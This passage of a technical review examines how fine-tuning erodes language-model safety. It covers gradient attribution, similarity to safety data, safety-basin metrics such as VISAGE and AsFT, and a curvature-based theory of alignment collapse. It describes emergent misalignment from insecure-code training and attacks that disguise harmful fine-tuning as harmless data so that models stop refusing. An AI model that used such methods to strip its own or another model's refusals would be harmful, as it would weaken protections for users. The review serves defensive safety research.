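Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as code with security flaws, starts behaving harmfully on unrelated subjects. They collected harmful answers from two such models to questions unrelated to code, then compared the gradients on these answers with the gradients on 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A good score should rank the insecure examples higher.

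| Model | AUC before training on insecure code | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

After training, the score separated insecure from secure code well in Mistral and slightly in Qwen. Before training, it was barely better than guessing in Qwen and worse than guessing in Mistral. Gradients could help investigators trace harmful behavior to its source once it has appeared, but here they would not have helped anyone predict it. The link between the code and the harmful answers was also specific to the model. When the researchers used the fine-tuned Qwen to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC was 0.247, meaning secure code usually scored higher.

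SQSD works best with gradients from late in a trial run, which also suggests that gradients become more useful for identifying dangerous examples as a model drifts. They still have some use at the start, since SafeTulu relied on a model that had not trained on Tulu 3. Reddy and colleagues suggest that insecure code is connected to harmful advice less directly than ordinary examples are to unsafe answers, which makes the connection harder to detect.

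### The methods flag different data

If these scores all measured the same danger, they should select similar examples. They often don't.

| Score | Ranks as more dangerous | Ranks as less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided gradient score | Lists, mathematics | No clear type |
| *DataShield*, on Dolly | Long answers, brainstorming, open questions | Classification, questions about a given passage |
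| Gradient size, on Dolly | Short answers, especially classification | Long answers |
| SimpleLoRIF, on Tulu 3 | Arithmetic stories, simple coding tasks, Python errors | Algebra, calculus |

The clearest conflict is over the Dolly dataset. The large-gradient examples that Bach and colleagues identified have answers averaging 11.5 tokens. Of these examples, 29% are classification tasks, about twice the share in the whole dataset, but *DataShield* ranks classification among the safest task types. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and each found that its high-ranked examples did more damage than its low-ranked ones.

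Both results could still be correct. Classification makes up less than a third of the large-gradient group, so other examples in it may cause most of the damage. The studies also trained on different numbers of examples, used different learning rates, and tested the models with different harmful requests. Training on very short answers could also affect the measurement, because automated judges sometimes mark one-letter answers as unsafe. The effect sizes favor *DataShield*. On Llama-3.1-8B, its highest- and lowest-ranked Dolly examples gave rates more than 80 points apart, compared with about 10 points between the large- and median-gradient examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that the shortest Dolly answers did the least damage.

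The patterns in Tulu 3 are harder to interpret. Direct tasks may teach a model to comply, which would explain why the filter removed simple Python functions and arithmetic stories. It does not explain why, in another coding subset, the filter removed general discussions of software design 1.75 times as often as average and tended to keep answers with code that runs. Nor does it explain the removal of failed Python runs, where the model's code produces an error and the model tries again, since these are hardly direct answers. The filter was also more likely to remove English conversations than those in other languages, although earlier studies had often linked fine-tuning in other languages to a loss of safety.

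The features that flagged examples share are therefore a poor basis for rules such as "avoid short answers" or "remove arithmetic." A feature can be common among them because it erodes safety, because it often occurs alongside something that does, or because it happens to affect the score. Telling these explanations apart requires training on data that differs only in that feature, as He and colleagues did when they rewrote ordinary answers as lists. Reddy and colleagues propose a similar test for tool failures, which would remove only the mathematics examples that contain Python errors, train on the rest, and check whether the attack success rate falls.

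## Is new data more damaging when it resembles the safety training data?

The scores described so far compare new data with harmful answers, or with a small set of refusals that researchers chose. Research on forgetting suggests comparing new data with the data that made the model safe. If the two are similar, fine-tuning may change the same features that refusals depend on. Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by doing their own safety training on base models that had none.

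### Damaging lists without harmful anchors

Hsiung and colleagues began with a smaller experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat. An earlier study by He and colleagues had used harmful anchors to find damaging examples in Alpaca, and most of those examples were lists. Hsiung and colleagues asked whether the anchors were necessary. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of examples with similar activations, and each cluster held a different type of question, such as mathematics or coding. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of lists, and did the same with a cluster from Dolly.

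| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate, Alpaca | Harmfulness rate, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples closest to harmful answers | 40.67% | 52.33% |
| 100 examples from one cluster | 56.33% | 68.67% |

The harmfulness rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that an automated judge marks as unsafe. It was 0% before fine-tuning and 75% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* considers whether lists may be harmful in themselves or a model may overfit to any set of examples that closely resemble one another. The researchers favor overfitting because the Dolly cluster also did a lot of damage. But the Dolly examples they print are mostly lists too, such as the names of the oceans or a set of musicians sorted into DJs and singers. The Alpaca result can't distinguish the two explanations either, because both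 groups of Alpaca examples were mainly lists. A cluster of similar examples that aren't lists, such as translations, would have been a better test.

### Choosing safety data by similarity

In the main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. The safety examples came from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts, each paired with Llama-2-7b-Chat's answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the resulting model on a new task.

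They chose the safety examples by their representation similarity to that task. As in the representation matching of He and colleagues, f(z) is the vector of final-layer activations at the last token of example z, here scaled to length 1. The activations come from a model that has learned to hold conversations but not to refuse. For a task with N examples, a safety example z′ gets the score

s(z′) = (1/N) Σ f(z) · f(z′),

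which is its average cosine similarity to the task's examples. The 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples with the highest scores form the high-similarity subset, and those with the lowest scores form the low-similarity subset. A random subset of the same size serves as a comparison.

This score equals m · f(z′), where m is the average of the task's activation vectors. It therefore measures closeness to the center of the task, and that center may not resemble any of the task's examples. Suppose half the examples lie at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), so that m = (0.5, 0.5). A safety example at (1, 0) is identical to half the task's examples but scores 0.5, while one at (0.71, 0.71) matches none of them and scores 0.71. The measure should work better for a narrow task than for a varied one.

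Two of the four tasks were ordinary datasets, Alpaca and SAMSum (16,000 chat conversations with summaries). The other two were 100 lists from the Alpaca cluster and 100 openly harmful examples.

### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B was almost equally safe whichever of the three subsets it was trained on. Its harmfulness rate was about 7% with 5,000 safety examples and about 21% with 1,000. The table shows the rates after fine-tuning.

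| Safety examples | Fine-tuning data | High similarity | Random | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| 5,000 | Alpaca with safety examples mixed in | 27.67% | 23.00% | 17.33% |
| 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| 5,000 | 100 lists | 74.33% | 72.67% | 71.67% |
| 5,000 | 100 harmful examples | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% |
| 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.33% | 56.33% | 45.33% |
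| 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.00% | 48.67% | 47.67% |
| 1,000 | 100 lists | 78.33% | 77.00% | 76.67% |
| 1,000 | 100 harmful examples | 76.67% | 76.33% | 76.33% |

Most rows follow the predicted order, with the least similar safety data giving the safest model, but two clearly do not. With 1,000 safety examples, the random subset did worst after training on Alpaca, by 8 percentage points. With 5,000, the low-similarity subset did worst after training on openly harmful examples. Similarity hardly matters in the other rows for harmful data, perhaps because training directly on harmful answers overwhelms any difference in the earlier safety training.

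### How certain is the effect?

The researchers report one result for each combination, without error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. The rates are consistent with a test of 300 requests. With 300 requests, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 42% is about 4 points, so the 5-point gap between high and low similarity on Alpaca could easily be due to chance. The 10.33-point gap with safety examples mixed in is about three standard errors. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, which reached 9 points in the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found.

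The pattern across models is more convincing than any single gap. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-13B and two Gemma 2 models, and the later version of the paper adds Qwen3-0.6B. When no extra safety examples were mixed in, the low-similarity subset produced a safer model than the high-similarity subset in 35 of 36 comparisons. It did so in all 18 comparisons on Alpaca and SAMSum, by an average of about 6 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

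But some of this difference existed before fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, Llama-2-13B started at 16.67% for high similarity and 10.33% for low similarity. After training on Alpaca, the rates were 52.84% and 48.67%, so the gap had shrunk from about 6 points to 4. It also shrank slightly in both Gemma models. These comparisons are approximate because the starting rates are averages over the four tasks. In these models, the low-similarity data seems to have made the model safer before fine-tuning, but no more resistant to it. Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-0.6B give clearer evidence about resistance because their high- and low-similarity versions started about equally safe.

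The amount of safety data matters more than its similarity to the task. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness rate of 56.33% with 1,000 random safety examples, 41.33% with 5,000 and 32.33% with all 7,774. In eight of ten comparisons across the five models, using all the safety examples was also better than using only the 5,000 least similar to the task. A developer with a large set of safety data would therefore usually do better to keep the similar examples than to remove them.

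Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data also had a larger effect. When they made up 3% of the data in the Alpaca run, the harmfulness rate fell by 17 to 22 points, depending on which 5,000 safety examples the model had learned from earlier.

### Overfitting, diversity or better refusals?

Hsiung and colleagues explain the result as overfitting. If the safety examples all resemble the later task, the model learns to refuse in a narrow range of inputs, and fine-tuning on the task then changes its behavior in that same range. With less similar safety data, refusals would depend on features that the task doesn't change. This matches the theory that new tasks do the most damage when they use the same features as old ones, but the experiment doesn't measure which features the models use.

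The low-similarity subsets are also more varied, with similarity scores spread over a wider range than those in the high-similarity subsets. They may therefore protect the model because they cover more kinds of harmful request. *When Style Breaks Safety* cites the study as evidence for diverse safety data, but Hsiung and colleagues emphasize a different conclusion.

Diversity alone doesn't explain all the results. A random subset should normally be more varied than one selected for high similarity, so it should give a safer model. The random subset did give a safer model in all nine comparisons on SAMSum, but it gave a less safe one in six of nine on Alpaca.

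Experiments that vary the diversity of the new data are also inconclusive. *When Style Breaks Safety* found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on instructions in many styles eroded safety less than fine-tuning on lists or poems. But *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which fine-tuned models on text generated by one or several other models, found that the effect of diversity depended on the size of the generating models. Using several small models led to fewer harmful answers than using one. Using several medium or large models could lead to more harmful answers when the test requests included a jailbreak.

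The high-similarity subset may also contain worse safety data. Some prompts in the pool may be mild enough that Llama-2-7b-Chat answered them instead of refusing. Those answers would resemble Alpaca's data more than refusals do, so they would tend to enter the high-similarity subset, and they would teach the model less about refusing. This could explain why several of the high-similarity models were less safe even before fine-tuning. The researchers do not describe removing such answers.

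The quality of safety data can have an effect of similar size. *Pharmacist* (2025) trains a selector to find the safety examples that best protect a model against later harmful fine-tuning. The selected examples lowered the harmfulness score by an average of 3.54% compared with randomly chosen ones. To isolate the effect of similarity, an experiment would need subsets that are equally varied, contain only refusals and produce equally safe models before fine-tuning.

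### Three levels cannot show a peak

Work on smaller networks often found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. The random subset's poor results on Alpaca don't establish the same pattern, because it was never the worst of the three on SAMSum and it mixes very similar examples with very different ones. Even if its examples were all moderately similar, three points could not show where forgetting rises and falls as similarity increases.

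The high- and low-similarity subsets also differ less than their names suggest, because two sets of 5,000 examples from a pool of 7,774 must share at least 2,226, or about 45% of each set. The subsets of 1,000 need not overlap, and with them the average gap on Alpaca and SAMSum was somewhat larger, at 7.5 points compared with 5.7 for the same four models. A better test for a peak would divide the safety data into five or ten narrow bands of similarity, train a separate model on each and repeat every run several times.

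### Similar safety data can help during fine-tuning

Similarity helps, however, when developers add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, studied users who disguise an attack by rewriting harmless datasets, such as multiple-choice questions, so that they teach obedience. Their defense uses another language model to rewrite safety examples in the format and style of the user's data, then mixes them into that data. This kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% on one set of harmful instructions, while other defenses allowed between 5% and 84%.

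*When Style Breaks Safety* tested a similar method on harmless data, adding only 50 safety examples to 10,000 instructions. Without them, training Llama-3.1-8B on requests for poems raised its attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests for poems by 39.4 points. Ordinary safety examples limited the rise to 16.6 points, while with safety examples written as requests for poems, ASR fell by 1.5 points. For lists, ordinary safety examples worked nearly as well as those written as requests for lists.

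The matched safety examples in these tests resembled both the training data and the test requests, which may exaggerate their advantage. When the training data was Dolly and the harmful requests kept their original wording, matched examples lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points and ordinary ones lowered it by 3.7.

These results are compatible with those of Hsiung and colleagues. New data that uses the same weights as refusals can damage refusals if safety training is already over, because nothing corrects the damage. When refusals are still part of the training, the same overlap lets each refusal example repair damage from the new data.

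Safety examples can also resemble the model's original safety data instead of the new task. That data is usually unavailable, so *GR-SAP* (2026) generates synthetic examples to stand in for it and makes them a small part of the fine-tuning mix. These examples preserved safety better than a public safety dataset did, and accuracy fell by less than 1% for most combinations of model and task. But *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing in random safety examples gave inconsistent protection, and concluded that some examples teach safety more effectively than others.

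### Using similarity as a predictor

Hsiung and colleagues propose that a company keep several models, each trained on different safety data. When a customer uploads a dataset, the company would fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar to it. Similarity could then be used to predict the damage before fine-tuning, but only by someone with access to the safety data. The researchers have not tested this procedure.

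They kept the task fixed and varied the safety data, whereas a company often has one model and wants to know which of two customer datasets will do more damage. With all 7,774 safety examples, Llama-2-7B was slightly less safe after Alpaca (32.33%) than after SAMSum (29.67%). For Llama-2-13B the order reversed, with 38.00% after Alpaca and 53.33% after SAMSum. They did not test whether similarity could have predicted this reversal, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

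Springer and colleagues doubt that similarity between datasets can explain safety erosion, because tasks that look alike can have very different effects. They point out that He and colleagues found damaging examples with gradients instead of simple similarity. This is only partly right, since matching by activations worked about as well as gradients on Alpaca, though it failed on school mathematics. Springer and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from the study that introduced the DriftCheck dataset. In that study, a model lost its safety faster when the fine-tuning data overlapped with the safety data, because fine-tuning overwrote weights that safe behavior depends on.

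## How far can a model's weights move before its safety fails?

The damage from fine-tuning depends on the starting model as well as on the data. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered a model's weights at random and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. Small changes made almost no difference, but refusals disappeared abruptly once the changes passed a certain size. They called the region where a model stays safe the "safety basin".

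### Adding noise to the weights

The method draws a random direction d, with one random number for every weight. Some layers have larger weights than others, so the researchers rescale the part of d that belongs to each layer i until it is as long as that layer's own weights θᵢ:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖.

They then move the weights by α times this direction and measure the attack success rate (ASR), written S:

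f(α) = S(θ + αd̂).

At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights. Two random directions give a surface instead of a curve:

f(α, β) = S(θ + αd̂₁ + βd̂₂).

Each plot has 20 steps along each axis. At every step the altered model answers 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, and the researchers score the answers by searching them for refusal phrases.

Peng and colleagues found a basin in all four models they tested: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to its original value around α = 0, then rose abruptly, almost as a step.

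Some of that rise comes from incoherent answers rather than harmful ones. At α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, Llama-2 produced gibberish, which counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrases. Scoring the answers with Llama Guard 2 gave a similar curve, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a later version of Llama Guard often marks incoherent answers as unsafe. Still, Llama-2 remained fluent between about α = −0.4 and α = 0.4. At α = −0.25, it solved an arithmetic problem correctly but also began a tutorial on computer viruses, so its safety had failed before its other abilities did.

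The sharp edge also depends on scoring each answer as a pass or a fail. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when answers were scored as right or wrong, but a smooth landscape when it measured the probabilities the model gave to answers. A model's weights can therefore drift toward the edge for some time while its attack success rate stays at zero.

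### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarize a basin in one number, VISAGE, which they average over three random directions:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], for α between −0.5 and 0.5, where S(α) < 100.

A higher score should mean a more robust model.

| Model | VISAGE | ASR before any change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.4 | 0.38% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.19% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 1.15% |
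| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 2.5% |

(The paper also gives 73.3 for Vicuna.)

The condition S(α) < 100 appears to exclude altered models that fail on every request. If so, a basin with a flat floor and vertical walls would score 100 regardless of its width. The researchers describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Removing the prompt cut an earlier Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8 without any change to its weights. A company would therefore need to measure the basin with the prompt it plans to use.

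Larger models seem to have wider basins. Peng and colleagues found this by comparing only the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Chen and colleagues have better evidence from six sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, barely had a basin, while the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

### Into the basin and out of it

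The same plots can follow the line between two real models. Peng and colleagues moved in small steps from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to the chat version. The ASR fell and was already low some distance before the chat model. This surprised them, because fine-tuning removes safety so easily that they had thought a small change to the chat model's weights in any direction might make it unsafe.

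They then fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and plotted its position after each one. The model moved further from its starting point every epoch and ended outside the basin. When they mixed in 100 safe examples, it stayed inside and kept refusing. These plots describe the damage well but can't be used to predict it, because one axis runs from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, so they can only be drawn after fine-tuning.

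VISAGE can be computed from the starting model alone, so it counts as an advance predictor. Peng and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama-2 and Vicuna on the same harmful data. With 10 examples, the ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests rose to 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. With 100 examples, it rose to 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama-2, which had the higher VISAGE score, stayed slightly safer. But with only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time, and the experiment did not include harmless data.

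### Why random directions are a poor guide to training

Random movement of the weights is spread over billions of dimensions, while training concentrates movement in a few. Suppose safety fails when the weights move more than a distance c along one direction u, and no other direction matters. In a model with p weights, a random movement of length r typically goes only about r/√p along u. A test that moves the weights in random directions will not detect a failure until r reaches about c√p, but training that moves them straight along u causes a failure at a distance of c. For 7 billion weights, √p is about 84,000, so the random movement has to be about 84,000 times as long.

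Real models have many sensitive directions, so this example exaggerates the gap, but measurements on Qwen2.5-7B show the gap is large. Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight, and the model still gave safe answers at least 90% of the time. The noise moved the weights a distance of about 251, which they compared with the distance the weights moved in several fine-tunes.

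| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 251 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
| Harmful data from AdvBench, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |

When the researchers moved the weights in the direction of the harmful fine-tune, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. That fine-tune had moved the weights about 3,500 times less than the noise did, so judging by distance alone would wrongly make it look the safest. Compared with a random direction, the basin was narrower and sharper along the Alpaca direction, and about as wide along the direction to Qwen's official long-context version of the model, which the researchers treat as training on familiar data.

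Chen and colleagues also derived a guarantee that holds for every direction. If a model with random noise of size σ in its weights is safe with probability q, then after any update Δθ, the noisy model is still safe with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖Δθ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With q = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed probability falls to 50% once the weights have moved 0.004, and to 2% at 0.01. Every fine-tune in the table moved further than that, so the guarantee is too weak to use in practice. A bound that covers the worst direction has to assume that training will find it.

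### The narrow basin in AsFT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured the basin along directions that have some meaning for safety. They define the alignment direction as the difference between the safety-trained model and its base version:

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_base.

They get a harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful data. For each direction, they record the largest relative change that leaves the model safe.

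| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

So a basin can be dozens of times wider in one direction than in another. The researchers call this shape a narrow safety basin. They do not give its width in the direction that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights, which is the width that matters most for predicting safety erosion.

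They also report that harmful directions are almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. This comparison is hard to interpret because, by a formula that Peng and colleagues cite, two random directions among 7 billion weights should have a cosine of about 0.00001, much smaller than either figure. In a space that large, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one, including directions that do no harm.

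AsFT is a method for staying inside the narrow basin during training. It splits the weight update ΔW into a part along the alignment direction and a remainder, C⊥ΔW, and penalizes the remainder:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖².

Most of the tests used 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely. AG News is a set of news articles to sort by topic.

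| Training data | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, no harmful examples | 2.4% | 1.6% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| AG News, 10% harmful | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| SST2, 10% harmful | 48.0% | 6.0% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| GSM8K, 10% harmful | 56.0% | 14.4% | 23.8% | 26.0% |

AsFT removed most of the damage from the mixed data with little loss of accuracy. The harmless AG News run provides little evidence about safety erosion, because ordinary training did almost no damage there.

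It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the choice of direction. If the alignment direction is a single line among billions of dimensions, the penalty restricts nearly all movement. Yang and colleagues tried penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead, and the harmful score stayed high, but that penalty would restrict almost nothing. A better control would penalize all movement equally. The alignment direction also contains everything else the model learned between its base and chat versions, such as how to hold a conversation.

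### Does a wider basin mean less erosion?

VISAGE describes only the model, so it gives the same forecast for every dataset. It cannot explain why the model that Alssum and colleagues tested became far less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K than on SST2. At best, a company could use it to predict which of several models will stay safest after fine-tuning on the same data.

The evidence for even this use is mixed. Bach and colleagues measured VISAGE for two models before fine-tuning both on the same three selections from Dolly. Qwen2.5-7B had a higher starting score than Llama-3.1-8B (78.5 versus 67.7), so it should have stayed safer, but it had the higher ASR after all three selections. This is the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found, though again with only two models. Bach and colleagues also set the range of α separately for each model, so the two starting scores may not be comparable.

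Within each model, the fine-tunes that raised the ASR most also lowered VISAGE most. Qwen's VISAGE score fell to 65.5 after training on examples with medium-sized gradients and to 48.8 after training on those with the largest. This suggests that the model had moved closer to the edge of the region where it stays safe, since fine-tuning changes a model's position in weight space, not the landscape around it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a consistent result, with the shape of the loss on harmful content differing by only 1.46% before and after fine-tuning. A low VISAGE score after one fine-tune might therefore predict that the next will do more damage, which would be useful for models that are fine-tuned several times.

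Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *LoX* that a model's starting ASR is a poor predictor of how well its safety will withstand fine-tuning. They gave Llama-2-7B different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K. Two versions started at 0% ASR, but the one trained on 65,600 safety examples ended at 15%, and the one trained on half as many ended at 32%. In a plot that included the direction of fine-tuning, the version with the most safety training sat in a narrow valley.

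Their method, LoX, pushes the weights further along the strongest components of the change made by safety training. This moved the model to a flatter area, and its attack success rate after fine-tuning on Dolly was 7%, compared with 52% without LoX. The model also became less helpful even before fine-tuning, and answered some harmful requests with just "No." The experiment supports the idea that distance from the edge matters, if it is measured in the direction that fine-tuning will move the weights. Here the researchers got that direction from models that had already been fine-tuned.

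Chen and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, but they measured forgetting of ordinary text instead of safety. They trained six small language models with different optimizer settings, measured how well each withstood random noise, and then fine-tuned them all over the same distances in weight space. The model that withstood noise best also forgot least. The researchers conclude that resistance to noise reliably predicts resistance to forgetting, but the model that ranked third under noise forgot the most after fine-tuning on mathematics. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.5 for mathematics. None of these studies compares basin width with later safety erosion across enough models to show whether one predicts the other.

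### Adding direction and distance

Let w(u) be the distance that a model can move in direction u before its ASR passes some limit. If training moves the weights by Δθ in roughly a straight line, safety fails when

‖Δθ‖ > w(Δθ / ‖Δθ‖).

The starting model determines the function w, but the data and training settings determine Δθ. Forecasting requires estimating both the direction and length of Δθ before training begins.

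Gradients on the new data could supply the direction along which to measure the safety basin. Chen and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B's basin along the gradient directions of two sets of programming examples, one with deliberate security flaws and one without. The basin was much narrower along the insecure direction, while the model's general knowledge held up equally well along both. This measurement requires no fine-tuning if the gradients come from the starting model. The result is promising, but it covers only one model and one pair of datasets, and neither dataset was an ordinary harmless one such as Dolly or GSM8K.

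The length of the path is harder to estimate from the training settings alone. In the two Alpaca runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a learning rate about three times as high moved the weights 13 times as far. A short trial run could give a better estimate, but the forecast would no longer be made before any training. Treating the path as a straight line is also an approximation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues link the loss of safety to a drift toward danger that accumulates during fine-tuning. The curvature of the loss function can also turn training toward a narrow part of the basin, even when the first steps point elsewhere.

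## Why can training that starts out harmless to safety still erode it?

Random changes to a model's weights do little harm, and a simple argument suggests that harmless fine-tuning should be almost as safe. Suppose that safety depends on d directions in weight space and that the model has n weights. For an update in a random direction, the expected share of its squared length that lies along those d directions is

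d/n.

If a model has 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, those directions make up about one in 7 million of the independent directions in which the weights can move. There is no obvious reason for training on school mathematics to move the weights along the few directions that control refusals, so it should rarely do so.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues call this false reassurance, because training does not move weights at random and safety depends much more on some weights than on others. They cite earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. They also argue that even if the first gradient on the new data is at right angles to every direction that safety is sensitive to, later gradients may not be, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

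### The Fisher matrix as a measure of safety

To make this precise, Springer and colleagues need to measure how much safety depends on each direction. They use the Fisher matrix. Let θ₀ be the weights of the safe model, u a request and a an answer that the safe model gives to it. The vector

s = ∇log p(a | u; θ₀)

points in the direction that raises the probability of that answer fastest. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over many requests and answers, and a small change Δθ in the weights raises the safety loss by about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, as before. F has a set of special directions at right angles to one another, its eigenvectors, and each has a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how sensitive the model's answers are to movement along it. If Δθ goes a distance aⱼ along eigenvector j, whose eigenvalue is λⱼ, the formula becomes ½ Σ λⱼaⱼ². Moving 0.1 along a direction with an eigenvalue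 of 100 raises the loss by 0.5. Moving the same distance along one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 raises it by 0.00005.

Guo and colleagues reach the same formula without the idealized assumption that Springer and colleagues need. They define the safety loss as the divergence between the new model's answer probabilities and those of the safe model. This divergence is zero at θ₀ and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero. However, the divergence can increase without any harm, for example when the model starts refusing in different words.

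### A case with two weights

A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show how the path can turn. Both start at zero. Increasing x improves performance on the new task, and safety depends only on y:

fine-tuning loss = −x + cxy,

safety loss = ½λy².

The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (−1 + cy, cx). At the start this is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. The gradient of the safety loss is zero there, so the first-order rule predicts no damage.

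Once x has grown, the second part of the gradient, cx, is no longer zero, and lowering y now helps with the new task. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, then x is about t, y changes at a rate of about −ct, and therefore

y ≈ −ct²/2,  safety loss ≈ λc²t⁴/8.

With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Training time t | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
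| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

Doubling the training time from t = 1 to t = 2 multiplies the safety loss by 16, from 0.125 to 2. If the gradient had instead had a constant component of 0.05 along y from the start, the safety loss would also have been 0.125 at t = 1, but only 0.5 at t = 2. Damage from direct overlap grows with the square of training time, while damage from a turning path starts more slowly and then grows faster.

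### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues generalize this to any number of weights. Let g and H be the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at θ₀. H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Let P be the projection onto the span of the d most sensitive eigenvectors of F. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts.

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** safety depends strongly on d directions and hardly at all on the rest. In symbols, λ_d ≥ λ, and the eigenvalues after the first d add up to at most ε, a small number.
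- **Initial orthogonality:** the first gradient almost misses those directions, ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** the gradient turns toward them as training proceeds, ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where γ is greater than zero.

The factor F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so turning toward a very sensitive direction adds more to γ. In the two-weight case, Hg = (0, −c) and γ = c√λ = 1.

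"Orthogonal" here means at right angles to the sensitive directions, not to Yang and colleagues' alignment direction. The sensitive directions can themselves be at right angles to the alignment direction.

Two theorems connect the condition to damage. One gives the cost of moving along the sensitive directions:

rise in safety loss ≥ ½‖F^½PΔθ‖² − O(‖Δθ‖³),

where O(‖Δθ‖³) stands for an error no larger than some multiple of ‖Δθ‖³. The other gives a minimum for how far training goes along them by time t:

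‖F^½PΔθ‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³).

If we substitute the second bound into the first and ignore the smaller terms, we get a rise of at least γ²t⁴/8, which matches the two-weight case. Springer and colleagues say the rise is proportional to λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the Fisher weighting, and their proof has no extra λ.

### When does the fourth-power law hold?

The law applies only during part of training. Very early, the εt term can exceed the γt²/2 term, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The law also holds only up to some time t₀, after which the approximations may fail, and the paper doesn't estimate t₀ for a real model. The theorems describe continuous movement along the exact gradient, while people usually fine-tune with Adam on random batches.

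The proof also has a gap. The weights move a distance roughly proportional to t, so the error term in the first theorem can be as large as a multiple of t³. For small enough t, an error that size is larger than any multiple of t⁴ and could cancel the damage.

If the safety loss in the two-weight case is ½λ(y + cx²/2)² instead of ½λy², the safe weights form a curve instead of a straight line. The Fisher matrix and the coupling at the starting point don't change, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But the fine-tuning path bends the same way as the safe curve, so the safety loss at t = 2 is about 0.0002 instead of 2.0.

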